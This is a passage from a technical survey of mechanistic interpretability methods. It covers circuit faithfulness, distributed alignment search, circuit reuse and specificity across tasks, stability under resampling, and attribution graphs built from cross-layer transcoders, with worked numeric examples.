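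High faithfulness also failed to predict whether a circuit was useful for making a model smaller, so it can't replace a direct test of a circuit's intended use. Seth and colleagues ranked the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with ten methods and removed the lowest-ranked 30%. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions with IBCircuit's ranking, 57.1% with EAP-IG's, and 51.9% when components were removed at random. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between faithfulness under patching and remaining accuracy was −0.78. These results come from one model, one task and one seed, and the sign of the correlation changed between tasks in a broader set of experiments.

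### Locating a variable such as "carry the one"

The causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model uses the method children learn at school: add the ones digits, carry a one if necessary, then add the tens digits. Researchers then test whether some part of the model's activations stores the carry.

An interchange intervention tests this with two prompts. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Using that carry in 17 + 25 would give 32. A researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, replaces the activations that supposedly store the carry with their values from 30 + 47, and checks whether the model now answers 32. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

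Replacing a whole activation vector would change everything stored in it, not just the carry. The carry may also be spread over many numbers in the vector. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, whose sum represents the carry and whose difference represents something else. The vector is (3, 1) for the first prompt and (0, 2) for the second. Replacing either number alone changes both the sum and the difference. Changing the first prompt's vector to (2, 0) gives it the second prompt's sum of 2 and keeps its own difference of 2.

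Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to replace in this way:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and start with random directions at right angles to one another.
2. For each pair of prompts, replace only the part of the vector that lies along those directions.
3. Compare the model's output with the answer that the hypothesis predicts.
4. Adjust the directions to make the two agree more often, and repeat.

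Mueller and colleagues compared DAS, which learns new directions, with methods that learn a mask to select which existing units to replace. The units were the vector's individual dimensions, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or directions from principal component analysis (PCA). SAEs are networks trained to rebuild an activation from a few active features, and PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most.

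The hypothesis for the multiple-choice tasks is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the choices are labelled A to D in the original prompt and E, Z, F and L in the counterfactual one, where the right answer is third. Replacing the position with the one from the counterfactual prompt should make the model answer C, the third letter in the original prompt, while replacing the letter should make it answer F.

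These are the results for Llama-3.1, averaged over the model's layers, as the percentage of correct predictions.

| Units replaced | ARC, letter | ARC, position | MCQA, letter | MCQA, position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 88 | 74 | 94 | 77 | 54 |
| Ordinary dimensions | 85 | 69 | 86 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 84 | 72 | 65 | 53 | 37 |
| SAE features | 74 | 55 | 80 | 58 | 38 |
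| Whole vector | 68 | 47 | 77 | 46 | 35 |

SAE features did worse than ordinary dimensions in every column, and the same was true on the multiple-choice tasks in Gemma-2. DAS's lead is unsurprising because it learned its directions from the hypothesis being tested. The comparison between SAE features and ordinary dimensions is fairer because the same kind of mask selected both. The result is evidence against SAEs as a way to isolate a variable that researchers have already defined, but it does not test how well they reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

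No method found the carry reliably. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry variable at all, or may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture.

One team in the shared task explored the second possibility by adding non-linear functions to DAS. Their simpler version raised the score for identifying a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%, but it scored 53% for the carry, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn to produce the predicted answers even if the model does not represent the variable. The higher scores therefore need further checks before they can be treated as evidence about the model.

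## Whether circuits are consistent and specific to a task

A faithful circuit can still reveal little about how the model does a task. The model may use different parts for different examples, so the circuit is an average that fits none of them well. Or it may use the same parts for every task, in which case the circuit describes the model in general.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately produced a faithful circuit that mixes two mechanisms. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with equal parts addition problems and prompts that list which object is in each box, after which the model must name the object in one of them. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as high as the scores of circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17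 on the box task, and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit shared 98% of its connections with one or both of the separate circuits, but its high faithfulness did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

### Measuring reuse, necessity and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B. Four of its six tasks (IOI, MCQA and the two parts of ARC) come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The other two are two-digit addition and Boolean logic ("true and (false or true) =").

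For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The units were either components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model) or single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least a share P of the example circuits, with P mainly set to 50%. To test the circuit, they set its units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

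Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so they also ablated a control: a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched in number and type. Their three measures are:

- Reuse@P = the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit
- necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy
- specificity gap = the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

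Suppose a task has four examples with the circuits ABCD, ABCE, ABFG and ACHI, where each letter is a component. A, B and C each appear in at least half of them, so they form the task's circuit. They make up 3/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 2/4 of the example circuits, so Reuse@50%, the average of these fractions, is 62.5%. At P = 100%, only A remains, and reuse falls to 25%.

If a model gets 80% of answers right when intact, 20% without the circuit's components A, B and C, and 60% without three random components, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.5. Ablating the circuit lowers accuracy by 80 − 20 = 60 points. If ablating the other five tasks' circuits lowers accuracy on this task by 57 points on average, the specificity gap is 60 − 57 = 3 points, so the circuit matters to the task, but hardly more than the other circuits do on average.

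### Consistent components and specific neurons

The results below are for example circuits of the top 10% and P = 50%. The gaps are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Circuits | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
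| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific to a task. Neuron circuits are task-specific but inconsistent, though the few neurons that do recur are very important. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG circuits for a task average 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total, and have a mean necessity of 0.57.

Some results differ from the averages. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Both kinds of circuit had low necessity on Boolean logic, but four of the five models got only 57% to 72% of these two-way questions right, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose. Ablating RelP's component circuits did only slightly more damage than ablating random components, so it is doubtful that these circuits capture what the tasks depend on.

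The tiny gap for EAP-IG's component circuits is also partly due to the size of the units. The addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks in both Llama models and about 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task, so the gap could hardly be large. Too few MLP blocks remain outside these circuits to form a control of matching type, so the necessity scores may be too high. Smaller circuits help only a little. Example circuits of the top 5% still showed almost no specificity in most cases, but with the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

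High reuse does not show that a model has learned a mechanism for the task. Li and Subramani tracked reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B, which has public checkpoints. Reuse at P = 95% was highest (44% to 67%) within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks, and then declined.

### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP show the same contrast between components and neurons, but they rank the importance of components differently. The rank correlation between their component scores on the same example averages only 0.36.

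Li and Subramani compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten components with four in common have an index of 4/16 = 0.25. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task overlap by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. A circuit therefore depends more on the method used to find it than on the task.

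*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that EAP-IG adds to the overlap. It covers only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks could not have caused the overlap it found. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG's top heads for different tasks overlapped by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the top heads from exact patching.

The JuntaLearner paper also measures specificity with a net score, which is the damage that patching a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage to other tasks. Damage is scaled so that patching every head counts as 1. Across three models and five tasks, with extra weight on small circuits, the average net score was 0.47 for exact patching, 0.45 for plain EAP and 0.29 for EAP-IG. JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of heads matter when patched together, scored 0.48 with one configuration per model. Circuits of attention heads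 can therefore be fairly specific, but a more elaborate gradient method does not necessarily make them more specific.

### Why circuits for different tasks overlap

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general work that every task needs, such as storing knowledge or turning tokens into a useful representation, but they did not examine what the blocks do. The other three components are attention heads. One attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attends mainly to the body of the prompt, including the digits in addition and the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the two.

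Perhaps circuits do contain task-specific components, hidden among the shared ones. To test this, Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not the other's. Ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the ablation harmed unrelated tasks at least as much as the task itself.

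Another possibility is that the tasks use different information inside the same components. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so one MLP block or head can serve many unrelated purposes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found something like this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) when they traced IOI in four languages. Their method, ACC++, identifies the low-dimensional signals that make each head attend where it does. The languages shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

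If mixed features were the only problem, circuits made of learned features should be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3% for these features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. The features were about as specific as neurons.

The IOI results suggest why reuse stays low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples did not affect accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

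Zero ablation might also exaggerate the overlap by pushing the network into an unnatural state. The conclusions were the same with mean ablation, as the table shows, and the accuracy drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for component circuits. But this check can't rule out the problem with MLP blocks, because mean ablation also removes most of what they contribute.

Circuits for different tasks could overlap because capable models combine general-purpose parts in different ways. This would fit the results of Rai and colleagues, whose circuits for addition and boxes shared many connections but could not do each other's task. Ablating a shared part can harm both tasks even if neither circuit can do the other's task.

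### Changing the sample or the settings

The circuit for a task can also change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with EAP-IG and related methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on IOI, "greater than" and subject-verb agreement. In one experiment they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, repeating some prompts and leaving out others (bootstrap resampling). They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. In this study, a circuit's error is the share of prompts on which it gives a different answer from the full model.

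| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under bootstrap resampling exceeds 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this criterion, with every resample giving the same circuit. The lowest overlap was 0.33, for the instruction-tuned Llama model on the "greater than" task.

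Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On IOI in the same Llama model, two variants of the method produced circuits of six and nine connections with only one in common. But the circuits in this comparison were very small and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well.

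Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP, which estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the estimate adds further noise.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the sensitivity to resampling with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation changed evenly between the two prompts. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change that actually happens in that step:

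score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results. If an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, and the gradients are 2 and 0, EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 and CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, or more.

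### Different wordings, different circuits

Wording still affected the circuits found with a better score. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared them. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the two groups' circuits. This does not necessarily contradict the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts, and did not paraphrase the agreement task.

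Franco and colleagues also found that circuits for single IOI prompts form clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depend on the order of the names, and in Pythia on smaller changes in wording. Rai and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by comparing 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. A circuit may therefore be faithful on an easier variant without explaining how the model handles a harder one.

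Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their attribution scores, then finding a separate circuit for each group. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because there are endlessly many ways to phrase it. Models trained to have few nonzero weights did not solve the problem. Their circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did their circuits for different tasks.

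### Editing a model through its circuits

Some researchers hope to correct a fact or change a behaviour by modifying only the components in its circuit. If those components are used for many tasks, changing their weights may worsen the model's performance on the other tasks. Li and Subramani note that this concern applies less to methods that adjust a direction in the model's activations, since these do not alter a whole component.

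An edit can also fail on the task it is meant for. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit that had been found using a single sentence. The patch should have made plural verbs more likely, but on another sentence it made singular verbs more likely.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares circuits for 200 individual facts in GPT-2 Large and finds that they overlap much more than random sets of the same size. The paper treats this overlap as an advantage for editing and suggests storing representative circuits and reusing them instead of searching from scratch for every fact. But general-purpose components would produce the same overlap. Comparing these circuits with circuits for unrelated tasks would help show whether the shared parts are specific to recalling facts. An editor would still need to test the edit on new phrasings of the fact and on tasks it shouldn't affect.

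## Attribution graphs built from learned features

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units that many tasks share. Single neurons are much smaller, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share neurons.

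Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, uses learned features as its units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt, the likely next tokens, and error nodes for what the features don't account for. Its edges are the linear effects of these nodes on one another.

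### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had already built circuits from features. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small model. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is the direction of a feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Most of the f values are zero. The last term, ε, is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, which was 1% to 15% of the variance.

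Leaving out the error term ε, the activity that no feature accounts for, would change the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues therefore kept the errors as separate nodes and scored them alongside the features, using integrated gradients with ten steps. The scores show how much of a behaviour depends on the errors. On subject-verb agreement ("The athlete that the managers like" followed by "do" or "does"), fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged the circuits, so the features alone were not enough.

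"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes using a circuit to correct a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. The classifier was trained on data in which gender always matched profession, so it learned to rely on gender. On balanced data, it got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. A human reviewer then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

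### From autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes them. One SAE feature usually affects a later one through MLP neurons, which are nonlinear, so a gradient gives only a local estimate of the effect. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP block's output from its input through a few active features, so it can replace the block. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found transcoder features at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAE features.

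Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The activations of the features in layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream and W_enc(ℓ) is a learned matrix, the encoder. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output in layer ℓ adds up what all the features so far write to it:

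ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each decoder W_dec is another learned matrix. Suppose a layer 1 feature with activation 2 writes 2 × (0.5, 0) to layer 3, and a layer 3 feature with activation 1 writes (0.2, 0.4). The reconstruction is the sum, (1.2, 0.4). If the real MLP output is (1.3, 0.3), the error is (0.1, −0.1).

Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

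λ × sum over features of tanh(c × size of the feature's decoder vectors × activation)

The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty works roughly like a count of active features. The penalty includes the size of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge.

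Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on an open model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip.

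### From a replacement model to a graph

A replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a CLT for GPT-2 small reached 59% token accuracy.

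A replacement model that gives a different answer can't explain the original one. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with two corrections:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and hold all attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in that run.
2. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction. These fixed corrections become the error nodes of the graph.

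The local replacement model now matches all the original activations and outputs exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match even when the CLT is badly trained, so it isn't evidence that the CLT captures the right mechanism.

Freezing these values also makes the effects between features linear. An attention head multiplies the vector at each earlier position by a fixed matrix and an attention weight, then adds up the results. The attention weights normally depend on the vectors too, but when they are held constant, doubling a vector doubles its contribution to the head's output. Normalisation likewise becomes multiplication by a constant. The features replace the nonlinear MLP neurons, and each feature's output is proportional to its activation. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold.

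The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × sum over layers of [d(s) · J · e(t)]

where a(s) is the source's activation, d(s) is the vector it writes in a given layer, and e(t) is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen heads carry a vector from one to the other. Suppose the source has activation 2 and writes in the direction (0.5, 0.2). One head carries this to the target's position with an attention weight of 0.8 and no change of direction, normalisation halves it, and the encoder vector is (1, 0.5). The edge is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.48.

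One backward pass from a target node computes the edges from all its source nodes. Unlike the estimates from edge attribution patching, these edges are exact for the local replacement model.

### A small graph

The following invented graph has one token, two features and one possible next token, "DAG". Each row lists the edges into a node.

| Target | From the token | From "Digital" | From "say D" | From errors | Total input |
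|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" feature | 1.5 | – | – | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say D" feature | 0 | 1.2 | – | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Logit of "DAG" | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

If both features are above their thresholds, each one's activation equals its total input. According to the graph, halving the activation of the "Digital" feature would therefore shrink its direct edge to the logit from 0.6 to 0.3. It would also lower the input to "say D" from 1.5 to 0.9, which would reduce the contribution of "say D" to the logit from 1.8 to 1.08. In total, the logit would fall by 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02.

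In real graphs, about a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the total absolute input to its target, so the shares add up to 1. They multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output, then add up these products to get the node's influence. "Say D" has an influence of 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.6. "Digital" has 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through "say D", so 0.68 in total. By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, but loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

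### Completing an acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The acronym is fictional, so the model has to derive it from the words.

The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D" for the first remaining letter and "say A" for the second. These feed into features for "say DA" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym that already starts with N. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

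Each of these steps is a group of similar features. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. The researchers grouped such features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. Features are often narrower than their labels suggest. In a set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

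To test the account, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations in one group of features at a time. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed "say DA", as the graph predicted. Suppressing "say A" at the same strength barely affected the output. The effect became clear only when they set "say A" to negative five times its original activation.

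### The replacement and graph completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens along paths without error nodes. In the small graph, the path through "Digital" alone contributes 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and the path through both features contributes 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the replacement score is 0.51.

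The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The shares are 0.75 for "Digital", 0.8 for "say D" and 0.8 for the logit, with weights of 0.68, 0.6 and 1, so the score is 1.79 / 2.28 = 0.79. This is higher than the replacement score because completeness gives partial credit to nodes that receive some of their input from error nodes, while the replacement score excludes any path that contains an error node.

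Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), in which each feature writes only to its own layer. These are the scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", with 10 million features of each kind.

| Transcoder | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

CLT and PLT graphs differ mainly in the replacement score, probably because CLT graphs have shorter paths. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features and tokens, a two-step path retains 64% and a four-step path retains 41%. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The PLT graph included a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the CLT merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the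 computation if the original model goes through those steps.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a comparison of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2 small. They found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs with about the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. Better reconstruction did not guarantee a better graph, since adding a direct linear connection to PLTs reduced their reconstruction error but generally did not improve their replacement scores.

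Later CLTs have scored higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but these are hard to compare with Anthropic's results because the models and prompts differ. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) chooses the most active features across all layers at once instead of a fixed number per layer. With the same total number of active features, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the graph completeness score by 0.008 on a set of 100 prompts.

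The 20% loss from pruning is also a drop in the graph completeness score, with the pruned nodes counted as errors. Computing either score requires no changes to the original model. A high score means that features account for most of the influence in the local replacement model, which may still work differently from the original.

### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence computed from the graph was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

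Some agreement between the graphs and the intervention experiments is expected, because the experiments kept attention patterns frozen. Under that condition, testing a direct edge largely repeats the calculation that produced it. If a graph has a chain from feature A to B to C, suppressing A is almost certain to suppress B, so the real test is whether C and the output change as predicted.

A broader test compared how changing an earlier feature affected later layers in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). Agreement was much worse after further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Frozen normalisation may explain this, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement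 model does not.

The tests of individual graphs were also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to reverse activations instead of setting them to zero. In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", separate paths compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

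In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested a mechanism on many prompts instead of one. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote "an", and fed into features that promote that article. Ablating features for the planned noun made the correct article less likely when it was "an", and multiplying their activations by five made it more likely where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway. The effects were much weaker when they froze all the other features, which supports the indirect path in the graphs from the planned noun through other features to the article.

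The method fails on some prompts. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to add these features to the graph by hand.

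### Why the model attended where it did

The largest gap in what attribution graphs explain comes from freezing the attention patterns. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show why the attention heads attended to that word. Similarly, when Haiku chooses option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" but does not show why Haiku chose it.

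Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is

score = q · W · k

where q and k are the residual stream at the position that attends (the query position) and the position it attends to (the key position), and W is a matrix belonging to the head. If q and k are both sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, plus terms for errors and constants. Suppose a feature at the query position has activation 2, a feature at the key position has activation 3, and W gives the pair a strength of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score.

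Understanding an edge also requires knowing which attention heads contribute to it. Information can pass between two distant layers through an enormous number of combinations of heads, so Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. Each edge then covers only one layer and splits into separate contributions from each head. The drawback is that effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

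The researchers found two steps in the "Aunt Sally" example. Some heads first copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active. At the second "Aunt", other heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest, presumably because other heads otherwise compensate.

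In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to the option with an active "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option shifted the model's choice. Error nodes hid most of how the model recognised the correct answer.

When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, while others do so if they clash. Unexpectedly, the model does not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one to the input of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished right sums from wrong ones in a similar way.

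The method explains a head's attention score at each position but does not fully explain the resulting pattern, because the positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The negative terms are available, but researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts.

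### Open tools

Anthropic did not release its training code, but other groups soon built open versions of the method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes, prunes and displays a graph from a single prompt and lets users intervene on its features. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools for feature circuits supported at most 2 billion. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote separate implementations. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these replications confirmed many of the original findings, including a two-step path from a city through its state to the state's capital.

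Training the CLT is still the step that takes the most compute. Draye and colleagues released a library for training CLTs and used it to train one with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to models that take images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to an image generator.

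People without their own hardware can make attribution graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs there by August 2025. The site has since added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention.

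## Whether learned features give better circuits than plain neurons

Drawing an attribution graph for a new model requires training transcoders for it first. That training would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons gave equally good circuits. Early results suggested that they don't. In the subject-verb agreement test by Marks and colleagues, neuron circuits had to be far larger than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place.

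### Where to measure a neuron

In most current language models, an MLP block turns its input x into an output m in two stages:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) × (W_up x)

m = W_down h

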